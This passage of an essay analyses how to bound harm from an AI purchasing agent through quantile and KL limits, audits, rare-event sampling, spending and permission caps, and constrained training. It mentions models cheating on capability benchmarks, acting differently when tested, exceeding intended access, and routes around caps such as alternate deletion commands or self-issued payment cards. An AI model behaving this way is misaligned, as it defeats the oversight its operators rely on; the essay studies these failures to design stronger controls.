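The scoring problem also affects this test, because the company has to rank its base policies by capability. Counting cheating as success raised GPT-5.6 Sol's estimated horizon at least 24-fold. On a benchmark scored that way, the models that cheated most would rank higher, and capability would seem to increase harm even if it didn't. Counting cheating as failure would lower the same models' rank and could hide a real link between capability and harm. The company would do better to rank its base policies on tasks that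 leave no opportunity to cheat, and to measure harm on different tasks.

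## Tighten the relative limit as the base policy improves

A company that knows how much hidden harm its base policy causes on average can calculate how tight the limit has to be, and recalculate it for each new base policy. Calculating this indexed limit takes a single division, but measuring the harm is hard, and a wrong measurement produces a limit that only looks rigorous.

### The rule and its breaking point

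Let C be the base policy's expected hidden cost per task, and H the highest expected hidden cost the company will accept. A quantile limit keeps the expected cost at or below C/q, so the company needs C/q ≤ H, which means

q ≥ C/H

If H is $1,000 a task, the purchasing agent needs a q of at least 0.001 with base A, whose expected harm C is $1 a task, and at least 0.1 with base B, whose C is $100. Moving from A to B therefore cuts the largest permitted probability ratio, 1/q, from 1,000 to 10. With H fixed, each doubling of C removes one bit of selection.

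When C reaches H, q has to be 1, and the agent can only imitate the base policy. If C exceeds H, no quantile limit can guarantee acceptable harm, because even imitation causes more harm than the company accepts. A quantilizer might still cause less if the proxy reward happens to score harmful actions badly, but the company would then be relying on luck instead of the guarantee.

The best argument for indexing is that it keeps the guarantee and still lets the company benefit from a more skilled base policy, as long as C stays low. The human buyers' expected hidden cost is $425 an order, so the rule gives q = 0.425, and the agent saves about $1,890 an order. Suppose the company switches to the model that combines orders from several departments in 10% of cases and is otherwise no more harmful than the buyers. C and q stay the same, but average savings rise to about $3,070 an order, and the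 expected hidden cost is still at most $1,000. If the new model also did only a tenth as much harm, q could fall to 0.0425, and the agent would combine orders every time.

The rule can also make upgrading from A to B pointless. With A the agent may choose from the best thousandth of plans, and with B only from the best tenth. If B's plans aren't much better than A's before this selection, the company will save more by staying with A.

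### A KL budget for one named harm

A KL limit doesn't cap expected harm at a multiple of C, so the company has to name a harmful event and decide how often it may happen. Suppose the event has probability b under the base policy and the company will accept a probability of at most p. The budget K must then satisfy

K ≤ p ln(p/b) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − b))

This is the same inequality as before, with p now fixed and K unknown. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives it for a useful event, a correct answer to a mathematics problem, to show how far training must move a model that rarely answers correctly. *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) notes that the right-hand side falls as b rises towards p. So the budget has to shrink as the base policy becomes more likely to cause the harm. It reaches zero at b = p, where the company may again only imitate.

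The table applies both rules with H at $1,000 a task. The last row shows a base policy whose errors each cost as much as B's but happen a hundredth as often.

| Base policy | Lowest q | Highest error rate allowed | Largest KL budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.001 | 1 in 10 | 0.60 nats |
| B | 0.1 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.00014 nats |
| Like B, with rarer errors | 0.001 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.00059 nats |

A and the last policy have the same expected harm and q, but the last policy's KL budget must be about a thousand times smaller. The budget depends mostly on p, which has to be tiny when a single error costs $10 million.

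KL budgets this small leave the agent almost no room to improve on the base policy. In the chair example, 0.00014 nats would let the agent raise its savings by about $17 an order, while q = 0.1 raised them by $1,820. The KL rule also covers only the harm the company named, so the company must calculate a budget for each additional harm and use the smallest. A company that wants a KL limit for other reasons should probably add a probability-ratio cap for severe harms.

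### What to use as the index

C is hard to measure, so a company might tie its limit to something easier.

A general capability score is the easiest substitute to get, but also the worst. Of the three factors in C, the score may reflect the success rate and the damage, but not how often the base policy attempts harm. B and the version with rarer errors could get the same score but require values of q that differ by a factor of 100. If more capable models attempt harm less often, as some of the coding studies suggest, the index would tighten the limit when the company could loosen it.

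Fitting a curve of harm against capability for past models doesn't solve this. GPT-5.6 Sol always failed on AISI's hardened network, and a curve fitted to models that always failed there would not have predicted GPT-6 Astra's success.

Task length has the same weakness, since an agent that can work for longer won't necessarily attempt anything harmful. It is a reasonable index for a per-token limit, which has to tighten as tasks get longer. But a limit tied to METR's task-length estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol would vary at least 24-fold depending on how cheating is treated.

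The success rate on dangerous tasks is more useful because it is one of the factors in C. Suppose a purchasing agent attempts a break-in on one order in 100,000, 30% of attempts succeed, and each success does $10 million of damage. C is then $30, and q must be at least 0.03. The minimum q rises to 0.06 if the success rate doubles, and to 0.1 if every attempt succeeds.

The company could skip the test and assume that every attempt succeeds. It would then have to select somewhat less strongly, but underestimating the success rate could no longer make q too low. The calculation could still be wrong if the company underestimates the attempt rate, which a test that orders the model to attack doesn't measure.

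This also helps with saturated tests, which models pass every time. The success rate for the tested attack can't go above 100%, so the index should stop rising there. But the next model may manage a harder attack that does ten times the damage, and it will still get the same score on the old test. When a test saturates, the company should therefore build a harder one and treat C as unknown in the meantime.

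The remaining option is to measure harm directly.

### How many clean trials it takes

If an auditor finds no harm in n trials, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence. At that rate, the chance of n clean trials is about 5%.

To use q = 0.1 when an error costs $10 million, the company has to show that its base policy makes such an error in at most one of every 100,000 tasks. That takes an audit of 300,000 tasks with no errors. If B makes an error once in 100,000 tasks, it will probably make about three during the audit, and has only a 5% chance of passing. So the rule permits q = 0.1 for B, but the company would almost never be able to confirm that.

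The version with rarer errors would pass that audit 97% of the time. But to earn the q of 0.001 that its true error rate allows, it would need 30 million clean tasks. In general,

number of clean tasks = 3 × cost of one error / (q × H)

A company that can afford only 100,000 checks has to set q at 0.3 or higher, even if its base policy is much safer than those checks can show. So for rare and severe harms, the limit can depend more on the size of the audit than on the base policy.

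### Finding rare harms with fewer samples

Most safety tests draw one answer or a few for each request. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, drew 10,000. They gave five models 313 harmful requests, such as one for a phishing email. Developers had trained the models to refuse these requests, and the researchers used no tricks to get around that training. The table gives the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer.

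| Model | One answer, always taking the likeliest token | 10,000 random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The 8-billion-parameter Llama model looked safer than Qwen with fewer than about 1,000 answers per request, but less safe with more. An index based on a few answers could therefore rank two base policies in the wrong order. Size is also a poor guide, since the three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters range from 17.9% to 74.0%.

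To avoid drawing so many answers, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They make an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its internal activity that makes refusals less likely. They draw answers from this version and weight each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. For example, if the unsafe version commits a particular fraud in one order out of ten and the original does so in one out of 10,000, each such fraud counts as one thousandth of a fraud. 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, and the estimates matched those from brute-force sampling, which needed 10 to 20 times as many samples.

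A similar reduction would cut the company's 300,000 tasks to between 15,000 and 30,000, though nobody has shown that it holds for much rarer harms or for agents that take many steps. The estimate would also depend on guessing how the harm will happen, which a long run of clean trials doesn't. If the unsafe version commits fraud in one way and the original would do it in another, the estimate can come out far too low. People also have to check what the judge labeling the answers flags, because a judge that wrongly flags one harmless order in 10,000 would make a one-in-10-million harm look a thousand times more common.

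*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids the unsafe version by sampling only from the original model and periodically shifting effort towards half-written answers that seem more likely to end in the harm. This requires a way to recognize such answers before they are finished, which may be harder for a fraud that depends on a supplier's reply.

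Both methods look for rare answers to a given request, but harm may also come from rare requests. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) treats this as a related but separate problem. For the purchasing agent, a strange request from one department might be riskier than thousands of requests for chairs. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, with no intent to trick the model, could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. They had some success predicting the risk on new requests by extrapolating from the most dangerous ones in a test set.

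### When the model behaves differently in tests

All of this assumes that the base policy behaves the same in an audit as on real orders. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) shows that its expected harm can differ between the two by at most M × √(2I), where M is the most harm any task can cause and I is the information, in nats, that the model's internal state contains about whether it is in a test.

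This ceiling might be reassuring for ordinary failures, but it gives the company nothing to rely on for severe harms. Suppose M is $10 million and the company wants the difference to be at most $100 a task, which is B's entire expected harm. Then the model's information, I, can be at most 0.00000000005 nats, whereas a model that could always recognize a test would have 0.69 nats. No audit could establish that a model has so little information.

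It seems better to make the audit as much like the job as possible. The company could draw extra orders from the base policy in response to real requests and have the auditor check them, without placing any. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) suggests tracking the highest probability of the bad behaviour on any request so far in deployment. A developer could use the trend to forecast how much longer the system can run at low risk. This would also show when the requests have changed since the last audit, but it can't detect harms that the auditor doesn't recognize.

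### Setting q from the proxy's error

The rule also requires the company to choose H. In *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, a LessWrong post, Jeremy Gillen argues against setting q from a cost ceiling, because we know neither the cost function nor how much cost is too much. He proposes basing the choice on the reliability of the proxy reward, which we can estimate by comparing it with people's judgments on examples the system didn't train on. This is called soft optimization because the system optimizes only as hard as the proxy's reliability justifies.

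In the simplest version, which goes back to Taylor, the company knows only a limit k on the proxy's average error over the base policy's actions. It picks the q with the highest guarantee, which is the average proxy reward minus k/q. With k at $425, the best q is 0.6, as we found for the chair orders. If fraud and faulty chairs cost half as much, k would be $212.50, the best q would be 0.3, and the guarantee would rise from $925 to about $1,560 an order.

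Gillen's version replaces the single number k with a probability distribution over the true value of each plan. The best policy may then leave out the highest-scoring plans when their estimates are too uncertain, so it is not always a quantilizer. To extend this to long plans, he suggests choosing each step based on the steps already chosen, so that the limit applies to the whole plan.

This way, the company doesn't have to choose H, and the limit loosens automatically when the proxy gets better. But the company still has to measure harm. When hidden effects are only ever harmful, k equals C, and a test set that happens to contain no frauds will make both look small. Dropping H also means the method will accept a larger expected harm if the savings are large enough.

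A cautious estimate of k can cause problems too, by making the method too restrictive. In his toy examples, Gillen assumed an error bound more than ten times the actual error, because the theoretical bounds available for neural networks are about that loose. For one classifier of handwritten digits, the bound was 16% and the estimated error 1.8%. If the company put k at $4,250 instead of $425, the guarantee would be negative for every q, and buying no chairs would be the best choice under the method.

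A follow-up from AI Safety Camp, *AISC team report soft optimization Bayes and Goodhart*, examined what happens when the estimate is wrong in the other direction. An agent with correct beliefs about the proxy's errors could maximize expected value, because its beliefs would already discount implausibly high scores. If its beliefs are wrong, the original problem returns, because the agent selects the actions for which its error estimate is most over-optimistic. The team hoped soft optimization would help, but was still working on the experiments in 2023.

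One commenter on Gillen's post worried that people will always be tempted to let an agent optimize a little more, because each step does little extra damage and they learn only afterwards that they have passed the threshold. Gillen agreed, but thought a q derived from a theory might be slightly less tempting to change than one chosen by hand. The same applies to q = C/H, though perhaps less strongly, because anyone who wants a looser limit can raise H.

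### Keeping an older base policy as the reference

The company could keep setting the limit relative to an older, weaker policy with a long record. C would then depend only on that policy, so the company wouldn't have to remeasure it for every new model. Suppose the limit caps the probability ratio at ten. If the new model would break into a supplier's system once in a thousand orders and the old policy once in a billion, a limit relative to the new model permits break-ins in up to 1% of orders, while one relative to the old policy permits them in at most one order in 100 million.

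The cap restricts good new ideas just as much. If the new model combines orders in 10% of cases and the old policy did so in 0.1%, the agent can do so in at most about 1%. An older policy may also behave worse. In an earlier example, the model made false promises a tenth as often as the human buyers, so it would be a safer reference than the buyers. The old record applies only while the work stays the same.

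Huang and colleagues showed that a fixed reference can also stall training, even when the base model needs at most six draws on average to produce a best answer. Best-of-n avoids this problem because it always samples from the base model. If each draw has a one-in-six chance of producing a best answer, 26 draws will include one 99% of the time. It may therefore be better to apply the limit when the agent acts than during training.

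Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, do this with a probability-ratio cap set from data. They start with a safe policy, a record of the harm its actions caused, and a stated tolerance for expected harm. For any proposed cap, they limit the new policy's probability for each action to the cap times the safe policy's probability, then rescale the probabilities. They estimate the harm under that cap from the recorded harms, weighting each by how much likelier its action has become. To be cautious, they add one imaginary action with the worst possible harm and the largest weight.

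The method tries caps from smallest to largest and chooses the last one before the harm estimate exceeds the tolerance. Testing every cap and taking the loosest that looked safe would favour caps whose harm was underestimated by chance. Expected harm under the chosen cap is at most the tolerance plus a term that is small if replacing one record would barely change the cap. This guarantee requires the safe policy's expected harm to be within the tolerance, the same condition as C ≤ H. If no cap passes, the agent uses the safe policy.

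In one experiment, a small language model designed sequences meant to resemble those in biomolecular engineering. Without a cap, more than 80% of its proposals were soon invalid. With a tolerance somewhat above 60%, it found slightly better sequences than without a cap, probably because it wasted fewer tests. In another experiment, the method chose training data for three prediction tasks and kept violations at the target of 20%.

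Those failures were common and inexpensive. But when one error can cost $10 million and the tolerance is $1,000 a task, the imaginary worst case alone requires about 10,000 clean records before the method allows even imitation of the safe policy. A tenfold cap would require roughly 100,000. That is fewer than the 300,000 in the earlier audit, partly because this guarantee holds on average over possible sets of records rather than with 95% confidence.

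## Cap the resources and access a system may use

The limits discussed so far all depend on how much harm the base policy would cause, and a company may never be able to measure that for rare, severe harms. It can limit inputs without that measurement, such as how much money its agent spends, how long the agent runs or which systems it can reach.

### What a $50,000 cap does

Suppose the payment system caps the purchasing agent's spending at $50,000 a task. Base B makes an error in one task out of 100,000, and each error costs $10 million. If the whole loss comes from spending, such as paying for goods that never arrive, the cap reduces the loss per error to at most $50,000. With q = 0.01, the agent makes an error in at most one task out of 1,000, so the cap lowers the ceiling on its expected loss from $10,000 a task to $50.

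The table repeats the calculation for the other two base policies and for a KL limit.

| Base policy | q = 0.01, no cap | q = 0.01, $50,000 cap | 5 nats, no cap | 5 nats, $50,000 cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $100 | $6,200 | $6,200 |
| B | $10,000 | $50 | $4.9 million | $25,000 |
| C | $100 | $0.50 | $3.5 million | $18,000 |

The cap makes no difference to base A, whose errors cost only $10,000. It helps most under the KL limit, which barely restricts how often a rare error happens. Even an agent that had no relative limit and made an error on every task couldn't lose more than $50,000 a task through spending.

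The cap also makes a relative limit easier to set. If the company accepts an expected loss of $1,000 a task, then without the cap, q must be at least 0.1 for B. With the cap, B's own expected loss is $0.50 a task, so q can be as low as 0.0005. The audit for q = 0.1 also shrinks, from 300,000 clean tasks to 1,500.

A cap on each task still lets losses add up. With a cap of $50,000 per order, a company that places 250 orders a year could lose up to $12.5 million. The company can also set one monthly budget for all orders and all copies of the agent, so that running more copies doesn't raise the total.

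### Enforcing a cap outside the model

Telling the agent in its prompt to spend no more than $50,000 isn't a cap, because the agent may misread or ignore the instruction. Something the agent doesn't control has to refuse the payment. The purchasing company might set these ceilings:

| Input | Ceiling | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $50,000 a task | Card issuer or payment processor |
| Number of actions | 12 payments a month | Payment processor |
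| Running time | Authority to pay expires after a day | Payment processor |
| Computing | $20 of model use a task | Software that runs the model |
| Permissions | May read purchasing records but not change them | Database |
| Network access | Approved suppliers' sites only | Firewall |

AP2 is a set of technical rules for purchases by AI agents. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a user who won't be present for the purchase first approves constraints on it, using a screen that no language model controls. The agent then prepares an order and signs it with its own digital key. Before releasing a means of payment, the provider checks the order against the constraints. This check must run in ordinary deterministic code, because the protocol treats the agent as a potential attacker. The protocol also recommends that the agent's authority last only as long as the agent needs to finish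 the job.

AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the constraints a user can set on payments, including a price range, a running total, approved payees, dates and a maximum number of payments. To enforce the running total, the checker adds each new payment to the earlier ones and refuses any that would exceed the budget. Even a simple cap can be written down incorrectly. The specification defines the top of the price range as a whole number of cents, but its example gives 100.50. A programmer who confused cents with dollars could turn a $50,000 cap into a $5 million one.

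The payments company Stripe issues cards for agents. According to *Issuing for agents*, a business can cap each purchase and each month's total, restrict a card to certain kinds of seller, and have its own software approve every charge. By default, if that software doesn't respond within two seconds, the card's standard rules apply. Stripe's *Issuing spending controls* adds that a new card with no stated limit gets a $500 daily limit, and that no single authorization can exceed $10,000 unless Stripe's support staff remove that limit.

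Spending can slightly exceed these caps. Stripe's running totals can lag by up to 30 seconds, so an agent that placed many orders at once might exceed its monthly limit. Sellers can also add tips and fees later, which can raise the final charge above the amount approved. Stripe gives the example of a $75 authorization that becomes a $92 charge. A company that can't afford to lose more than $50,000 should therefore set the cap somewhat lower, or keep less money in the account.

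AWS's *Create a payment session* describes a payment session that expires at a set time and can also have a budget. The service denies further payments once the session expires or the budget is spent. TechInformed's *AWS lets AI agents pay through Stripe and Coinbase* reports AWS's claim that its infrastructure enforces the spending limits, so the limits should hold even if the agent doesn't cooperate.

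Caps on computing are often looser. Anthropic's *CLI reference* documents the controls on Claude Code, an agent that writes programs and can run commands on a computer. One option stops a run when the estimated cost of using the model reaches a chosen amount, but the run can exceed that amount, and earlier spending doesn't count when someone resumes a conversation. Ten runs of one conversation with a $5 cap could therefore cost $50 or more. Another option limits the agent's turns, but there is no limit by default. When a relative limit applies to each token, a cap on the number of tokens would also limit the total departure from the base policy.

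In Claude Code, an operator can forbid particular uses of a tool or remove the tool. A rule against a deletion command blocks only calls that match it as written, so the agent might delete the same files with a different command. A restricted mode removes the built-in tools that run commands or fetch web pages, unless the operator asks for them by name, and confines the file tools to chosen folders. Removing a tool is safer because the operator doesn't have to foresee every way of misusing it. But the agent may have other tools that do the same thing. The setting for choosing built-in tools doesn't affect tools from connected outside services, which the operator has to block separately.

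These caps don't work if the agent can change them. Stripe's customers can change or remove a card's limits at any time, and can let an agent create cards. A purchasing agent with that ability could issue itself another card, so the company should not give it that ability or the password to the payment account.

In several tests in 2026, agents went beyond the access their developers intended, so a company shouldn't assume that its caps will always hold. If the $50,000 cap failed in one out of 100 errors, the ceiling on B's expected loss would be about $150 a task, three times the figure we calculated.

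### Harms that involve little or no spending

A spending cap does nothing about many of the ways a purchasing agent can hurt the company:

- **A bad contract.** The agent could commit the company to $2 million of furniture over five years. Each monthly payment would be about $33,000, which is under the cap.
- **Deleted records.** Deleting invoices is free, but the company may then be unable to prove what it paid.
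- **Leaked information.** The agent could win a discount by emailing one supplier's confidential prices to another.
- **Faulty goods.** A $3,000 order of bad chairs could injure people and lead to claims far above the price.
- **Fraud.** The false promise in the chair example costs $40,000 in legal trouble, but it brings money in.

Rewarding the agent for saving money makes this gap worse, because the agent will tend to favour actions that involve little spending, which the cap can't stop. If it broke into a supplier's pricing software and ordered chairs for a cent each, it would use almost none of a $50,000 budget.

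Most of the remaining risk can come from a small share of errors that the spending cap doesn't cover. Suppose B makes errors that each cost $10 million, and one in ten is a bad contract while the rest are overspending. With q = 0.01 and the spending cap, the expected loss per task is at most $45 from overspending and $1,000 from bad contracts.

The company can close some of these gaps with permissions. It could give the agent read-only access to records and require a person to sign every contract. To do this, it has to list everything the agent can do, such as paying, signing, deleting and sending messages. That list is probably shorter than a list of all the harms that could follow, but the company can't remove every item on it, because the agent has to send messages to negotiate.

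### A fixed budget buys more as models improve

The main objection to capping resources is that a more capable system can do more with the same dollar of computing or hour of running time, just as 6.6 bits of selection achieve more when the base policy offers better plans. A fixed cap on resources therefore limits effects only relative to the model's capability.

We can test this for computing by looking at prices. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combines model prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with scores on science, mathematics and programming tests. Among models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score, the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of five to ten each year.

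At that rate, a cap of $20 a task buys what $100 to $200 would have bought a year earlier. Or take the attack on AISI's hardened network, where the median successful run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168. A $100 cap on computing would have stopped at least half of those successful runs. If the cost of the attack fell as fast as the benchmark prices did, the median would be between $17 and $34 a year later, and the cap would stop far fewer. (A long cyberattack is not much like a benchmark question, so the real rate could be quite different.)

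The price also fell fastest for the best performance. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, it fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of scores and 1.7-fold a year for the lowest. A cap on computing power may therefore lose its effect soonest for the most advanced abilities.

But Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of running the best models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because those models are larger and reason for longer. A fixed budget would have kept an agent from using them fully. When the cost of running the test was held constant, GPQA scores improved at about half the usual rate, although cost made much less difference to results in mathematics and programming. So a cap on computing can slow the growth of an agent's abilities, but it doesn't stop it.

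Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds much slower change. Zhu estimates how the list price per token changed across the market for models of equal capability, rather than following the cheapest way to reach a score. From January 2025 to July 2026, that price fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. At that rate, a fixed budget would buy about 1.7 times as much each year. Two months account for half of the change, and there was no clear fall in the first seven months of 2026.

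The price per completed task is closer to what a per-task cap limits, but Zhu's estimates of how it changed depend on the starting month. The estimates to July 2026 are a rise of 36% a year from April 2025, a rise of 120% from September 2025, and a fall of 38% from March 2026. The uncertainty interval for each estimate includes zero change. Zhu also used a single measurement of each model's token use, from the summer of 2026, for all the earlier months.

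These results don't refute the faster estimates. Zhu notes that Emberson and Roodman of the research group Epoch AI estimate that the cost of a given level of performance falls about thirteenfold a year, and that the per-task data cover only 14 of the 87 models they used. An agent or company looking for the cheapest way to do a job will also do better than the market average. The faster estimates are therefore the safer assumption when setting a cap.

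Zhu found that the prices of existing models fell only about 7% a year and that nearly all the improvement came from new models. A cap on computing therefore loses most of its effect when the company switches models, which is also when it has to recalculate a relative limit.

A cap on the number of arithmetic operations weakens only as algorithms improve, while a cap in dollars also weakens when chips get cheaper or sellers compete harder. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut prices by a factor of 3.22 each year, with a 90% interval from 1.54 to 6.75, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026).

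### The debate over training-compute thresholds

Governments have the same problem when they regulate AI models by the computation used to train them. A developer that exceeds a threshold may have to report the training, accept monitoring or stop. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) supports such thresholds because computation is measurable, developers of the most advanced models need it, and regulators can act before a model exists. But it acknowledges that better algorithms would soon make any fixed threshold outdated.

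In an example from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), training a model takes 10,000 H100 chips in 2022 but only about 1,000 in 2024 if algorithms become three times as efficient each year.

*The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 a year. Regulators would have to keep lowering any threshold on training computation, and dangerous training could eventually move to small clusters that nobody monitors. According to the paper, regulation based on computation would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip were enough for such training. Going from 10,000 chips to one would take about eight years at a threefold annual improvement and just over two at sixtyfold, if the trend lasted that long.

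Efficiency gains may not apply equally to small and large training runs. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an analysis that found a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 and attributes all but a factor of about 2.6 to changes whose benefit depends on scale. If that is right, small runs have gained much less than large ones, and a single chip is further from being enough. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports a direct search for models that matched earlier ones with less computation, but there was too little data to check whether progress depends on scale.

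Thresholds might also slow the algorithmic progress that undermines them. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out that researchers need computation to develop and test better algorithms, so restricting it may slow them down. This applies only to limits that cover much of the industry. The purchasing company's cap of $20 a task does not affect how fast others improve their algorithms.

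### Why caps on money and permissions last longer

The objection applies much less to money and permissions than to computing. An agent capped at $50,000 can't lose more than that by spending, however capable it is. If the agent lacks permission to delete database records, a smarter model still can't delete them unless it finds a way around the restriction.

The spending cap weakens over time if the agent may pay anyone, because $50,000 spent on computing or other AI agents buys more capability each year. The company can prevent this by limiting payments to approved office suppliers. It is harder to limit what the agent can do with permissions it needs for the job. A more persuasive agent might use the same email account as before to talk a manager into signing a bad contract.

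A company can also revise its caps, and it can change a payment limit in minutes. It might divide its computing budget by five to ten each year, based on the frontier price estimates, and check the figure whenever it switches models. Regulators move more slowly, though the European Commission can update the computation threshold in the EU's AI Act without Parliament's full approval. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* notes that this does not settle how experts should choose the new number.

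People can also loosen a cap when they revise it. Stripe suggests removing limits for trusted agents with broad tasks. Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay* describes a consumer wallet that required a person to approve every purchase at launch, and the company plans to let users decide when agents can buy without asking. As agents improve, their owners will want to give them larger budgets, so the cap may rise just as agents become able to do more with each dollar.

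## Cap the effects a system may have

A spending cap can't stop an agent from defrauding a supplier, because the fraud brings money in. A cap on effects could stop it, because it limits the harm itself, regardless of how the agent causes it or what the base policy is. But somebody has to estimate the harm before it happens.

### A ceiling on expected cost

Suppose the company knows the hidden cost c(a) of every action. It can then look for the policy P that solves this problem:

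maximize Σ P(a) U(a), subject to Σ P(a) c(a) ≤ d

Here U is the money saved and d is the highest expected hidden cost per order that the company will accept. When an agent makes a series of decisions, researchers call this problem a constrained Markov decision process. There can be several cost functions, each with its own limit.

The formula doesn't include the base policy. For example, suppose the agent chooses between an honest order and a fraud that saves more, and the company switches to a base policy that commits fraud more often and does more damage each time.

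| | Old base policy | New base policy |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud under the base policy | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 |
| Cost of one fraud | $40,000 | $400,000 |
| Most fraud allowed by a KL limit of 1 nat | 9.5% | 36% |
| Expected cost at that rate | $3,800 | $143,000 |
| Most fraud allowed by d = $1,000 | 2.5% | 0.25% |
| Expected cost at that rate | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The cost limit requires fraud to become rarer as it becomes more damaging, while the KL limit allows more of it.

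A cost limit can also allow larger savings than a quantile limit. In the chair example, keeping the cost within $1,000 an order required a quantile limit of 0.425, and the agent saved about $1,890. If the $1,000 ceiling is applied directly, the best policy buys from the unchecked seller in 98.7% of orders, commits fraud in the other 1.3%, and saves about $3,025.

Under a ceiling, the agent may still accept a large harm for a small saving. Always buying from the unchecked seller would save $3,000 at an expected hidden cost of $500. The agent's policy saves another $25 but adds another $500 of expected harm. If the company can put a dollar figure on a harm, it should subtract that figure from the score. A ceiling makes more sense for harms that the company can measure but doesn't want to trade against savings, such as injuries.

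The constraint also depends on accurate cost estimates. If faulty chairs cost $5,000 an order instead of the estimated $500, the constrained agent's expected hidden cost is about $5,440. The quantilizer's is about $1,530, because it can't make any action much more common than it was among the human buyers.

### A KL limit and a cost limit in one algorithm

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, use both kinds of limit to train simulated robots. At each update, they search for the policy that most improves the reward while keeping its predicted total cost at or below d and its average KL divergence from the latest policy at or below δ.

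The KL limit mainly keeps the predictions accurate. The algorithm estimates a new policy's costs from situations that the old policy reached, which works only if the two policies behave similarly. After each update, the algorithm measures KL divergence from the updated policy, as in recipes that reset the base policy, but the cost limit d stays fixed.

The agent can still exceed d by a little, or in the worst case by a lot:

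cost after an update ≤ d + √(2δ) × γε / (1 − γ)²

Here γ is how much each step counts relative to the one before, and ε is the largest change in expected future cost, in any situation, from choosing the next action with the new policy instead of the old one. If δ is 0.01 nats and ε is $1, the overshoot is at most about $13 when γ is 0.9 and about $1,400 when γ is 0.99. Achiam and colleagues also derive an update that never breaks the limit, but its steps are too small to be practical.

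### Harmful answers from language models

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) applied a cost limit to a language model. Crowdworkers judged the helpfulness and harmfulness of its answers separately. The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgments and a cost model on the harmfulness judgments, with a cost of zero marking the boundary between harmless and harmful answers.

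Safe RLHF was meant to keep the cost of every possible answer at or below zero. Reinforcement learning offers no straightforward way to guarantee that, so the method limits the average cost instead. During training, the weight on cost rises when the average is above the limit and falls when it is below. According to *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), the method also keeps a KL penalty.

The starting model, Alpaca-7B, gave harmful answers to 53.08% of the test prompts. After three rounds of training, the figure was 2.45%, and human evaluators also found the answers more helpful. Seven fixed weights on cost were also tested, and none balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well as the adjustable weight.

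They retrained the cost model in each round, on new answers and on prompts people had written to provoke harmful answers. Its accuracy at distinguishing harmful answers from harmless ones was 95.6% in the first round and about 85% in the next two, perhaps because the cases had become harder. So a company that keeps the same ceiling may still have to update its cost model whenever the policy improves.

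Later methods change where or how the limit applies. For instance, *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the base model unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model generates text.

### A low average with a disaster in it

A limit on average cost lets very safe answers make up for harmful ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. If one answer has a cost of −10 and another a cost of 5, the average is −2.5 and the model passes, although the second answer is harmful. One model they tested met the limit even though nearly half its answers were unsafe.

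The RePO method counts every negative cost as zero, so a safe answer can't offset a harmful one. The table gives the share of answers each judge rated safe.

| Starting model | Training | Cost model | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Instruction tuning only | 41.6% | 22.0% |
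| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | 91.5% | 68.6% |

RePO did better according to both judges. The cost model's figures are probably too favourable, because the same model supplied the training signal. GPT-4 judged a mostly different set of prompts, so we can't tell how much of the gap between the columns comes from training against the cost model.

The purchasing company's hidden costs are never negative, so it doesn't have this problem. But as with base C, a low average can still include a rare disaster. A ceiling of $1,000 on the average hidden cost per order permits a one-in-10,000 chance of losing $10 million.

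A statistical test of the average may not catch this. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) trains a model and then tests it on held-out prompts. The procedure calculates an upper confidence bound on the model's average cost and releases the model only if the bound is within the limit. Otherwise, it reports that it found no solution.

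Suppose the company ran such a test on 1,000 orders. If each order had a one-in-10,000 chance of disaster, there would be a 90% chance that the test included no disasters. In that case, the standard calculation, a t-test, would give a reassuring bound based only on ordinary orders, because it assumes that the sample average is roughly normally distributed. The researchers also describe a bound that doesn't need this assumption. But if an order can cost up to $10 million, that bound couldn't be lower than about $387,000 after 1,000 orders, at 95% confidence.

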